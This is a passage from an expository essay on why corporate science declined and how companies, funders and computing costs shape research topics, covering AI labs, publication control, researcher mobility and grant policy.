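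The drug industry does not fit this explanation well. Drug companies kept publishing, even though few industries buy more from universities and start-ups. They may need their own scientists to judge what they are buying. In every industry the 2015 study covered, companies that published more also cited newer science in their patents.

Competition law helped to create corporate laboratories early in the twentieth century by making it riskier to buy rivals, which gave companies such as General Electric and DuPont a reason to invent for themselves. When American enforcement eased in the 1980s, buying rivals became easier again. The antitrust break-up of AT&T in 1984 also removed the source of Bell Labs' money by ending AT&T's hold on local telephone companies. Antitrust is a good explanation of what happened to Bell Labs, but the 2018 article does not test it across companies. Works in Progress'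 *The rise and fall of the American R&D lab* treats the period of great laboratories as a brief exception and considers aggressive antitrust cases against firms that grow organically an obstacle to the laboratories' return.

Managers under shareholder pressure to meet quarterly profit targets may cut the research that takes longest to make money. Investors did become less patient. Annual trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 12 percent of listed shares in 1960 to 73 percent in 1987. But Arora and colleagues found that from 1997 to 2007, European companies without listed shares cut their publications about as fast as those with them, so pressure from the stock market cannot be the main cause there. The European decline also counts against explanations that rest only on American laws.

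During the Cold War, a company that won a government research contest could often expect to receive a production contract without further competition. Contracts awarded without competition fell from nearly 60 percent of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30 percent in the mid-1990s, according to Arora and Belenzon, so a company that did the research could be less sure of making the sale.

### Rivals who use the research

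Several of these explanations depend on who uses the results. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) weigh the benefit a company gets from using its own science against the profit it loses when rivals use it.

In their model, research lowers a company's cost of developing new products but may also lower a competitor's. Suppose a research project costs 10. It saves the company 14 in development, and competitors who read the results take away 2 in profit, so the company gains 2. Years later, a similar project that also costs 10 would save the company 18, but competitors would take away 9. The company would lose 1, so it cancels the project, even though the research has become more useful to it.

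The study used patent citations to measure the two effects. Citations to a company's scientific articles counted as internal use when they appeared in its own patents and as spillover when they appeared in rivals' patents. The study covered 3,807 American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. Science was worth more to companies that used it in their own patents and less to those whose rivals used it, and companies published more or less accordingly.

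Adjusted for the number of patents and publications, rivals' citations rose roughly tenfold between 1985 and 2015, while internal citations rose about fivefold. Arora and colleagues tried to isolate a causal effect by using tax credits that led rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to the company's science, but they do not claim to have shown one.

Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, found that companies also gain when outside scientists build on their published work, because the companies use the new findings in later inventions. Shvadron separated this effect from the quality of the original article by using the nearly random way journals assign manuscripts to issues. More follow-on research led companies to invest more in the subject and to patent more. A company would therefore like academics to read its articles and competitors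 to ignore them, but publishing makes the articles available to both.

### A loss or a division of labour

Aghion and colleagues' model suggests that companies were right to leave basic research to universities, and that the great corporate laboratories lasted only while monopoly profits could cover their researchers' wages.

The messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 show the new arrangement at its best, since no single organisation could easily have done all the work. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic science, start-ups including BioNTech and Moderna developed the technology, and the drug company Pfizer tested, produced and distributed one of the vaccines.

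Other inventions are harder to pass along in this way. The transistor needed physicists, chemists and metallurgists who could walk into one another's laboratories. Bell Labs' metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making wartime radar parts, and they later reduced the impurities in germanium to about one part in ten billion. Arora and Belenzon judge that the transistor would not have succeeded commercially without this work. In the model, each stage is finished before the next begins, which leaves out this kind of exchange.

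Start-ups replace corporate research more in some fields than in others, because venture capital goes mostly to software, digital products and biotechnology, and much less to materials, hardware and clean energy. A start-up with a new battery material may need a large company to manufacture it, and a company that knows this can offer a low price. If large companies no longer do research, fewer of them will be able to recognise a good material, so the start-up will have fewer buyers competing for it.

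Market evidence cannot show whether companies sensibly handed research to others or dropped work that nobody else took up, because investors value research by what the company can gain from it. The 2018 study found that research had become less valuable to its owners while inventors went on using science as much as before, which fits either explanation.

The decline looks most like a sensible division of labour in fields such as drugs, where a discovery can be transferred as a patent or a physical sample, and most like a loss where the knowledge is spread across a team. Companies never withdrew from research completely. In 2017 American business funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research, or 43 percent of the national total.

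### Have large firms recovered?

DISCERN, a dataset that matches American listed companies to their patents and publications, originally ended in 2015. *DISCERN 2.0* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 2021. The preliminary count is 979,002 publications, of which 762,412 date from 1980 to 2015. The average was therefore about 36,000 a year from 2016 to 2021, up from about 21,000 a year in the earlier period.

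Large companies were publishing more science in total, but their patents grew even faster. The same preliminary figures imply about 54 publications for every 100 patents up to 2015 and about 42 afterwards. The totals also don't account for company growth, and in the earlier data, publications per dollar of sales roughly halved between 1980 and 2015.

The recovery is clearest in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and robotics, where Shvadron, using DISCERN 2.0, found significant increases in company publications. Large companies expect to sell something in these fields, so much of the new work may be oriented or applied research rather than a return to the kind of basic research Carothers did at DuPont. The data also exclude privately owned companies, which in 2021 included OpenAI and Anthropic.

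### Industry's share of AI research

Companies made 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to the AI Index, as cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). A model can count as notable because it advances the state of the art, attracts many citations or is widely used. Expensive models have an advantage on all of these criteria, so the figure reflects who can afford to train large models more than who has the ideas.

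*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from a company, up from 22 percent in 2000. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose more, from 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020.

Money explains part of this. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent in a year on DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory.

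AI research also suits company laboratories for some of the same reasons that semiconductor research did. When Google rebuilt its translation service around neural networks, software engineers rewrote the scientists' code, hardware engineers modified the chips, and database engineers handled the training data. A university department could not have assembled this team, though it could have had the idea. Google also had many products that might use a result, as Nelson's argument requires, and a search business profitable enough to pay for unsuccessful research.

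Rivals can also use the research a company publishes. In 2017 Google scientists published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Google used it in search and translation, and OpenAI used it to build GPT and then ChatGPT, which became a competitor to Google's search engine. The reasoning of Arora and colleagues implies that a company in Google's position should afterwards do more research that it can use itself and share less of it.

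### DeepMind and FAIR move closer to products

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and for years let it work mainly on problems far from Google's products, such as the board game Go and protein folding. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's protein work, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the rest. Chesterman and Loy describe the award as disorienting for universities, because a company had conceived, carried out and paid for the DeepMind research.

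Nobel-level research at companies is not new. Bell Labs contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. DeepMind relied on academic work to build AlphaFold, which it trained on protein structures that laboratories around the world had measured over decades and deposited in a public database. It then made AlphaFold's predictions freely available, so much of the value went to outside biologists, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up a separate business to design drugs with the technology.

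By the time of the prize, Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. It did so in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, to speed up work on the models it named Gemini. In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into the merged group, making Hassabis responsible for a consumer product as well as research.

Meta's FAIR laboratory started out more open but went the same way, losing computing power to the product teams. In June 2025 Meta put its AI work, including FAIR, under a new division, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there, some of them at FAIR.

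In both companies, managers took more control as the technology came closer to sale, which is what Aghion and colleagues would expect. But competition probably mattered just as much. Google had been able to sell products based on language models for years before it merged its laboratories, which it did after a rival had shown how large the market was.

### Company research in pure mathematics

In late 2026, AI companies worked on problems unrelated to any product. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carries a $1 million prize. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the fluid speeds in the equations infinite.

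On November 20, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

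Theorems cannot be patented, and the companies released the proofs for free. Arrow's reasoning implies that a business would have left such work to universities, so the companies must expect some other return.

Testing models is the most convincing motive. A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, and a proof-checking program can confirm a solution without relying on anyone's opinion. Ordinary tests were also becoming too easy. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark. Proofs that software can check are also useful in training, because developers can reward correct reasoning automatically. Arora and colleagues found that companies will pay for research they can use internally, and this work fits that description,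 although the company uses the method rather than the theorem.

Reputation explains better than testing why the companies chose such famous problems and released results within hours of each other. A model can be tested just as well on an obscure conjecture, but customers and investors who can't follow a proof can still understand that a company's system solved a problem with a $1 million prize. The argument over credit also suggests that being first mattered. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

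Whoever is right, the dispute resembles the problem Hellmann and Perotti analysed, in which an inventor has to reveal an unfinished idea to someone who could complete it. A mathematician working with a company's AI system may now be using a competitor's tool.

Letting mathematicians such as Alpöge publish on a classic problem may help a company recruit people who would otherwise stay in universities, but this is harder to show. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare job offers, as Stern did for biologists.

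The scientific value of these proofs depends on what people learn from them. In January 2026, when an AI solution to Navier–Stokes was still speculation, Chesterman and Loy argued that the value of solving a hard problem lies mainly in the new concepts and methods it produces. Fermat's Last Theorem mattered for the mathematics people invented while trying to prove it. A proof that arrives in 88 hours might skip that stage. But mathematicians can study a proof after it appears, and some results settle more than one question. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies two other central conjectures.

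The choice of problems looks much like the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani predict. Two companies with enormous computing power worked on fluid equations and on VP ≠ VNP at the same time, though each would have gained little credit for coming second. A single planner would probably have assigned one of them to different problems.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, universities' main advantage is that they can hire scientists for less. These projects also weaken that advantage, because a company pays no wage premium to direct 10,000 copies of a program. Its main cost is computing power, and companies have far more of that than universities do.

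## What company scientists publish and which topics they choose

Any company that lets a scientist publish makes the same kind of trade as the AI companies that gave away their proofs, though usually with less at stake.

### Why a company publishes and why it refuses

Suppose the battery company's chemist works out why the electrode cracks and wants to publish the result. The paper could help the company recruit other chemists, who would see that it does serious science and lets its staff take credit. It could reassure a carmaker thinking of buying the battery, or a regulator judging its safety, because independent referees would have checked the evidence. It could also stop a rival from patenting the same finding, since a patent has to cover something new.

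Sauermann and Stephan (2013), in *Conflicting Logics?*, cite earlier research showing that companies publish to block rivals' patents, advertise their scientific ability and position their products. Publishing also makes it easier to work with universities, and scientists who trained at universities may bring the habit of publishing with them.

But the paper could also help a competitor fix its own electrodes. If cracked electrodes cause fires, injured customers could use the paper in court to show that the company knew of the danger. A finding that the battery wears out sooner than a rival's would embarrass the company even if nobody sued. Other results stay private without anyone deciding to hide them, because they are too minor for a journal or exist only in the design of the product.

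Large technology companies had further reasons to be open about AI. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) suggests that a new method was worth most to a company with its own data and computing infrastructure, so a rival without these gained less from reading about it. The biggest companies also worked in neighbouring markets and did not compete directly. This reason weakened once several of them began selling chatbots.

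### What 5,018 scientists reported

Sauermann and Stephan used a 2003 survey by the US National Science Foundation to compare scientists in companies with those in universities. Their sample contained 5,018 life and physical scientists with PhDs who spent much of their time on research. About 36 percent worked for companies.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly basic research | 70% | 6% |
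| Mainly applied research | 28% | 58% |
| Mainly development | 2% | 36% |
| Very satisfied with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Published at least once in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Average papers in five years | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Applied for a patent in five years | 16% | 50% |

Academia and industry differ most in the type of research they do, and overlap much more in freedom and publishing. More than a quarter of the academics did mainly applied research, and most of the company scientists had published recently.

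Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of agenda control, because a scientist who doesn't want much freedom can be content with little. Among company scientists, 61 percent called independence very important, compared with 81 percent of academics. But the gap in satisfaction remained after Sauermann and Stephan adjusted for this preference. It also shrank only slightly when they compared people doing the same type of research, so the applied nature of company work does not explain most of the gap.

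The difference in preferences seems to come at least partly from selection, because it appears even among scientists whose employers had had little time to change their tastes. Among those who had finished their PhDs within the previous three years, 60 percent of scientists in companies and 74 percent in universities called independence very important.

Satisfaction with independence also varied within each sector. Academics off the tenure track were less satisfied than those on it, and scientists in larger companies were less satisfied than those in smaller ones. An earlier version of the study, Sauermann and Stephan's *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (2011), had suggested that large companies might instead allow more freedom, based on Nelson's argument about diversified companies.

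Publishing also varied by field. In companies, 71 percent of life scientists had published in the previous five years, compared with 54 percent of physical scientists. In universities, the figures were 94 and 90 percent. Companies also employed a larger share of their life scientists in basic research (8 percent, compared with 4 percent of physical scientists), perhaps because biomedical companies gain more from such research.

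Company scientists publish less than academics partly because they do more development, which leads to fewer papers. To allow for this, Sauermann and Stephan predicted how much scientists with the same background would publish if they all did applied research. The predicted chance of publishing at all no longer differed significantly between sectors, but academics would still publish about 10 or 11 papers in five years, and company scientists about 5 or 6. It seems that companies seldom forbid publication altogether, but that their scientists publish a smaller share of their work.

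### Which AI topics companies choose

The survey shows what kind of research scientists did, but not which problems they studied. Klinger and colleagues compared the topics of AI papers in a public archive of preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. The archive held 1.84 million papers on all subjects by August 2020. A computer program grouped words that tend to appear together into topics, and the researchers kept 557 topics after removing vague ones. They then measured diversity in three ways.

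| Measure | What raises it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | An even spread of papers across topics | Whether the topics resemble one another |
| Weitzman | Topics that are far apart | How many papers each topic has |
| Rao–Stirling | An even spread across topics that are far apart | Nothing above, but it cannot show which of the two changed |

For a laboratory that works on two topics, the Rao–Stirling measure of diversity multiplies the topics' shares of its papers by the distance between them. Two topics count as far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose one laboratory divides its papers equally between recommendation systems and online advertising, and another divides them equally between recommendation systems and epidemics. Their balance is the same, but if the distance is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, the first laboratory scores 0.5 × 0.5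 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the second scores 0.20.

If the second laboratory cut its epidemic research to 5 percent of its papers, its Rao–Stirling score would fall to 0.038. Its Weitzman score would not change, because the laboratory would still work on both topics.

By most of these measures, AI research became more diverse after 2012, but its diversity levelled off from about 2017. To compare the sectors, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew separate samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all published after 2015. They calculated each of the three measures in three slightly different ways, and the company samples were less diverse in all nine cases.

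Papers with company authors were more likely to cover recommendation systems, advertising, the efficient use of graphics chips, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Papers without company authors were more likely to cover medical imaging, healthcare, epidemics, and law and ethics. Appropriability, or how much of the gain from research a company can keep, would explain much of this pattern. A company that improves its own advertising system keeps much of the gain, while most of the benefit from a better epidemic forecast goes to other people.

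The evidence that companies study a narrower range of AI topics is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions that had each published at least 75 AI papers. After adjusting for the year and the number of papers, they found that companies were clearly narrower on only two of the nine measures. The narrowest institutions included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, so smaller universities may supply much of the variety in academic AI research.

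Variety in research methods is not always useful. Klinger and colleagues accept that some academics may use older methods out of habit or because they lack the equipment for newer ones. They argue for preserving variety because it is uncertain which methods will matter later. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains modern neural networks, had few practical uses for decades, until computers became fast enough.

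### Influential papers and unusual papers

Research on a narrow set of topics can still be important. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the influence and novelty of AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. They measured influence mainly by citations, and novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. One highly unusual paper combined neural networks with Bayesian statistics to interpret chest X-rays.

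Among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74 percent more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth. Academic teams' papers were more novel, with a median novelty score 2.8 times as high as that of company teams' papers in 2020. Both differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority. Subfield mattered more than employer for novelty, with the gap between robotics and language processing about twice the gap between academic and company teams.

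Companies also led in building the most successful models. Liang and colleagues used a list of notable language and vision systems, on which 25 of the models from 2022 came from company teams and two from academic teams. To qualify, a model had to have at least 1,000 citations and be in use in large projects, and the second condition clearly favors companies.

Neither measure shows whether a paper was good. An unusual set of references may reflect a new idea or a pointless combination, and a paper can attract citations because many people use its software. Liang and colleagues also did not account for researchers who moved between sectors, so their results don't show whether companies steer researchers toward certain work or employ researchers already inclined to it.

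Papers written jointly by company and university scientists might show whether company involvement changes the research. In the sample of Liang and colleagues, such papers resembled company papers when the first and last authors worked for companies. When those authors came from universities, the papers were more novel and less influential, like other academic papers. (In AI, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author supervises it.)

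*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found a stronger association between company involvement and topic choice in about 9,250 AI papers whose authors had shared their code. Academic papers covered a wider range of topics than company papers, even in samples of equal size. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways, and papers written jointly by company and academic researchers were more similar to company papers than to academic ones.

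Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant difference in content between joint industry-academia papers and others. They examined 20,549 papers from two leading conferences between 2010 and 2023, of which 1,919 were joint. Academics led most of the joint papers, which may explain why their content was similar to that of other papers.

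Even a consistent difference would not prove that companies steer their academic partners. A company that wants to improve its recommendation system will look for professors who already study recommendation systems, so the resulting papers will cover a topic that interests the company even though the professors did not change what they study.

Academic and company research may also be growing more alike. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) found that language-processing papers from the two sectors became more similar between 2000 and 2022, particularly after major changes in technology. They compared the meaning of the texts and the proportions in which each sector mentioned specific methods, datasets and tools.

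This is consistent with the field narrowing. If academics and companies both replace their older methods with the transformer, the two groups become more similar and each becomes less diverse. The similarity score cannot show who followed whom. Academics may have copied companies, or both may have adopted a method because it worked.

### Researchers who move to companies

Studies that follow the same people from universities to companies can better separate the effect of whom companies hire from the effect of how companies direct their work. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) tracked 60,701 AI researchers, about 8 percent of whom moved from universities to companies. Those who moved had more publications and citations than both those who stayed in universities and those who had always worked in companies.

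Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tested whether publishing itself attracts a company's attention. They used data from a leading AI conference that makes public its rejected papers and referees' scores. About 18,000 people submitted to it for the first time between 2017 and 2020. The researchers compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected despite similar scores.

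Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join a top company and women more likely to get a tenure-track job. Company and university researchers would therefore differ even if employers had no influence on their work.

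Miserocchi and colleagues then compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the company group's publications had fallen by about 57 percent relative to the tenure-track group's. Their AI papers had fallen by 46 percent and their papers in other areas of computer science by 65 percent.

These figures imply a shift toward AI. For example, a researcher who would have published four AI papers and six others in a university job would publish about 2.2 AI papers and 2.1 others after moving to a top company, so AI's share would rise from 40 to 51 percent. After moving, the company group also produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in other areas.

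The shift is the best evidence here that moving to a company changes what a researcher publishes, but the employer may not have caused all of it. People who joined companies had been increasing their AI output before they moved. Some may have changed jobs because they wanted to do more AI research, and others may have written extra papers to get hired. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top companies reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,050 a year, and they warn that the estimate is too high if the movers had temporarily raised their output to attract an offer. It is too low if the movers' output would otherwise have kept growing faster than that of their peers.

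*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and found a similar drop in publishing. After moving permanently from a university to industry, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and received 530 percent more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

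*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that after researchers moved to companies, their work tended to become less novel and less influential. Their employers may have steered them towards safer projects. Another possible explanation is that companies tend to hire young researchers with many citations, and some of those early successes, like those of the HHMI investigators, may have been partly luck.

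### How AI companies control publication

Companies can control what their scientists release. Meta, for example, required additional review before FAIR could publish. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had adopted stricter publication rules, and Wired reported a dispute over OpenAI's economic research.

An earlier conflict at Google concerned a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental costs and the biases they learn from training data. Klinger and colleagues write that Google's opposition to the paper eventually led to the dismissal of two leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Google has disputed that account and said that Gebru resigned. Klinger and colleagues see the episode as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of the technology they sell. It is one case, and the paper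 was still published, in 2021. But researchers who watched the conflict could reasonably have decided to avoid the subject, in which case the dispute over one paper would also have influenced what others chose to study.

Economic research raises a similar problem, because a company that sells AI has an interest in what people believe about AI's effect on jobs. Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors who study that effect between May and July 2026, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Their research is meant for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that company backing could distort it.

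These economists were already studying AI and jobs, so their choice of topic would be weak evidence about whether the company steers their research. It matters more whether they can publish unwelcome results. Suppose a company's economists complete ten sound studies, five of which find that AI reduces hiring. If the company releases only the other five, every published paper will be accurate, but readers will get the wrong impression. The company could prevent this by agreeing, before the results are known, to publish them all.

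Rules that delay papers do less harm than rules that block them, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a company starts holding every paper for a year, its output will drop and then recover. A study that ends before the recovery would show the same drop as if the company had stopped publishing.

### When secrecy looks like a lack of interest

Studies of published papers cover only the research that companies release. Suppose a company has 100 projects, half on driverless cars and half on general methods of image recognition. It publishes 10 percent of the driving projects and 60 percent of the others, or 5 papers on driving and 30 on image recognition. A university also has 100 projects, 20 of them on driving, and publishes 90 percent of everything. Driving then accounts for 14 percent of the company's papers and 20 percent of the university's. Someone who counted papers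 would conclude that the university was more interested in driverless cars, although the company devoted far more of its research to them.

Autonomous driving counts as an academic topic in Klinger and colleagues' data, even though Alphabet's Waymo and other companies were developing driverless cars throughout the period. Their engineers may have had more reason not to publish than those working on reinforcement learning.

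Klinger and colleagues recognise that companies leave some research unpublished, and expect that research to be mostly applied. If so, company research is even narrower than the papers suggest. It could instead be broader if a company publishes mainly in the few fields where it wants to recruit and keeps its more varied work private. The direction of the bias probably differs between companies, and researchers cannot determine it from papers alone.

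Selective publication also affects comparisons of quality. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* found that company researchers published less than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper. The study suggests that company researchers may write up only the results they think are worth the effort. If academics also published only the best third of their papers, their average citations per paper would rise without any improvement in their research.

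In Houssard's sample, 4.7 percent of company papers went on from the preprint archive to formal publication, compared with 23.2 percent of academic papers. Teams made up entirely of company researchers wrote about 5 percent of all the papers in the sample but only about 1 percent of the formally published ones. A search limited to journals and conference proceedings would have missed most of their work.

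Much company research may go unpublished. Using employment records, Akcigit and colleagues found that 68 percent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, while industry produced about 32 percent of AI papers and about 95 percent of AI patents.

Patents account for some of the missing work, but not most of it. After moving to industry, researchers in the same study became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year and only 6 points more likely to receive a patent. Many therefore disappeared from both records while still employed, so papers and patents don't show what they were working on.

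## How funders, companies and computing costs limit academic choice

University scientists publish more of their work than company scientists do, so their papers give a fuller record of what they study. That record is less reliable as evidence of what they would have chosen to study. Aghion and colleagues' model assumes that academic funding doesn't depend on the topic, but few professors have such funding. A chemist who wants to know why electrodes crack may find that the only open grant competition is for battery recycling, that a carmaker owns the best data, or that the simulation needs more computing power than the university can afford.

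### What it costs to move a scientist

In its open competitions, the NIH lets scientists propose almost any research within its mission. It also issues *requests for applications*, which set money aside for a stated topic. Some of these topics come from Congress, whose members ask for research on particular diseases. Others come from NIH staff, who look for gaps in what the agency already funds. One NIH institute director wrote that such requests help "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

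*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. If scientists needed no compensation to change topic, they would apply to any request worth more than the open competition until the additional applicants removed the advantage. Suppose an open application has a 20 percent chance of winning $1 million, so it is worth $200,000 on average. If applying to a request is still worth $260,000 after everyone has decided where to apply, the $60,000 difference is roughly what applicants need as compensation for changing their work.

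Myers measured the distance between topics by comparing the text of each proposal with the scientist's earlier papers. Moving one standard deviation further from past work required about four times as much expected NIH funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted an earlier abstract that put the increase at $1 million a year.

A standard deviation is a fairly small change in research topic. In an example from the Myers appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away, and most outsiders would struggle to see the difference. In lecture slides from 2024, Myers (*The Economics of Science*) put the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that 10 percent more expected funding leads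 scientists to choose a project about 1 percent less similar to their past work.

A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, and scientists' specialised knowledge and preferences don't transfer easily. But the estimate may overstate the cost of distance alone. If NIH staff pick topics that scientists have avoided, some of the extra money compensates applicants for working on an unattractive topic.

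Funders therefore get much of what they want by attracting scientists who already do similar work. In Myers's data on who applies, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists responded to the size of a request for applications, but much more to its similarity to their previous work. A funder that announces money for battery recycling will mostly get applications from people who already work on something close to it.

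### Whether grants change what researchers study

Studies disagree about what happens after scientists receive a topic-specific (targeted) grant. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* examined Norwegian and Swiss scientists' publications before, during and after their grants. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the scientists' work as a whole shifted gradually, and about as much as the work of scientists with open grants.

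*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that after scientists won American clean-energy grants, their research became more similar to the grant topic than that of matched scientists. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that recruits newcomers, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation (NSF). A programme designed to attract outsiders can evidently do so, which may explain part of the difference from the Norwegian and Swiss results.

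Applying for a grant may influence scientists' choice of topic more than winning it does. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants moved towards a call's topic more than similar scientists who did not apply, but that rejected applicants moved about as much as successful ones. Writing a proposal may commit a team to a new subject even if the proposal is rejected. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, which Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have ruled out.

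It is also unclear how long such changes last and whether they are worth making. Myers found that the changes persisted, and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites other research in which the changes were temporary, and its own results suggest that leaving a familiar topic could make research less influential. The findings on publications and influence could both hold if the scientists who enter targeted competitions are unusually productive, as Myers's results suggest.

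A grant's length can also affect how freely its holder works. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) describes a survey experiment that offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if the researchers had tenure. This fits the idea behind the Howard Hughes appointments, that scientists explore more when a failure won't end their careers.

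### When a government withdraws from a topic

Moving scientists to a new topic is expensive, but a funder can make an existing one much harder to study by ending its grants. The NSF did this to misinformation research in April 2025. The agency's director said in a statement quoted by Eos, a magazine for Earth and space scientists, that it had ended awards "not aligned with NSF's priorities", including those on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to The Spokesman-Review, the agency's reason was that misinformation research could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens".

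The cancellations may have reached beyond the stated subjects. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist in Colorado, lost a grant for teaching people about AI. She had thought it was "totally safe" and suspected that the word "misinformation" in its summary was to blame (Zimmer and Miller, 2025). Zimmer and Miller counted more than 400 cancelled NSF awards within days of the announcement.

A federal court in California issued an injunction that June, and the agency reinstated some awards. Reinstatement did not always restore the research. NSF's *Updates on priorities* includes questions about what to do when a project's leader left the university or when the termination caused long delays.

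Scientists can also avoid a topic even when they haven't lost a grant. In early 2025, news organisations published a list of 197 terms, such as "women" and "climate crisis", that American agencies were flagging in grant documents. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studies economics working papers, which authors usually post soon after writing them. It compares papers from universities that depend heavily on federal research money with papers from those that depend on it less.

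After 2024, the share of papers using flagged terms about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. This fall is substantial, because only about 11 percent of papers in the study used such terms. About half of it came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, so authors changed more than their wording.

Economists receive little federal money, and the fall also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding. Rohner and colleagues therefore think self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do. However, the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The effect was smaller and not significant when they tracked individual authors and compared them by how much their own universities depended on federal money.

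Medical researchers also face uncertain federal funding. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported one analyst's count of 2,300 new NIH grants at one point in 2026, half the number a year earlier. Another former NIH employee found that many funding calls the agency had forecast in 2025 never appeared. The Wall Street Journal (2026) described scientists turning instead to foundations and private companies, which would then influence their research in place of the government.

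### Company ties in social media research

Scientists who study social media often need a company's help even if they don't need its money. The platforms hold the data, and only they can run an experiment on all their users. For example, a professor who wants to test whether a feed makes people angrier may need the cooperation of the company that designed it.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted a tie if an author had worked for one of these companies, received its funding, or published with its employees, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

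| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a tie that the rules would cover | 49% |
| Papers in which readers could see a tie | 20% |
| Papers with a company employee as an author | 8% |
| Papers with ties, among those declaring no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with at least one tie | 21% |

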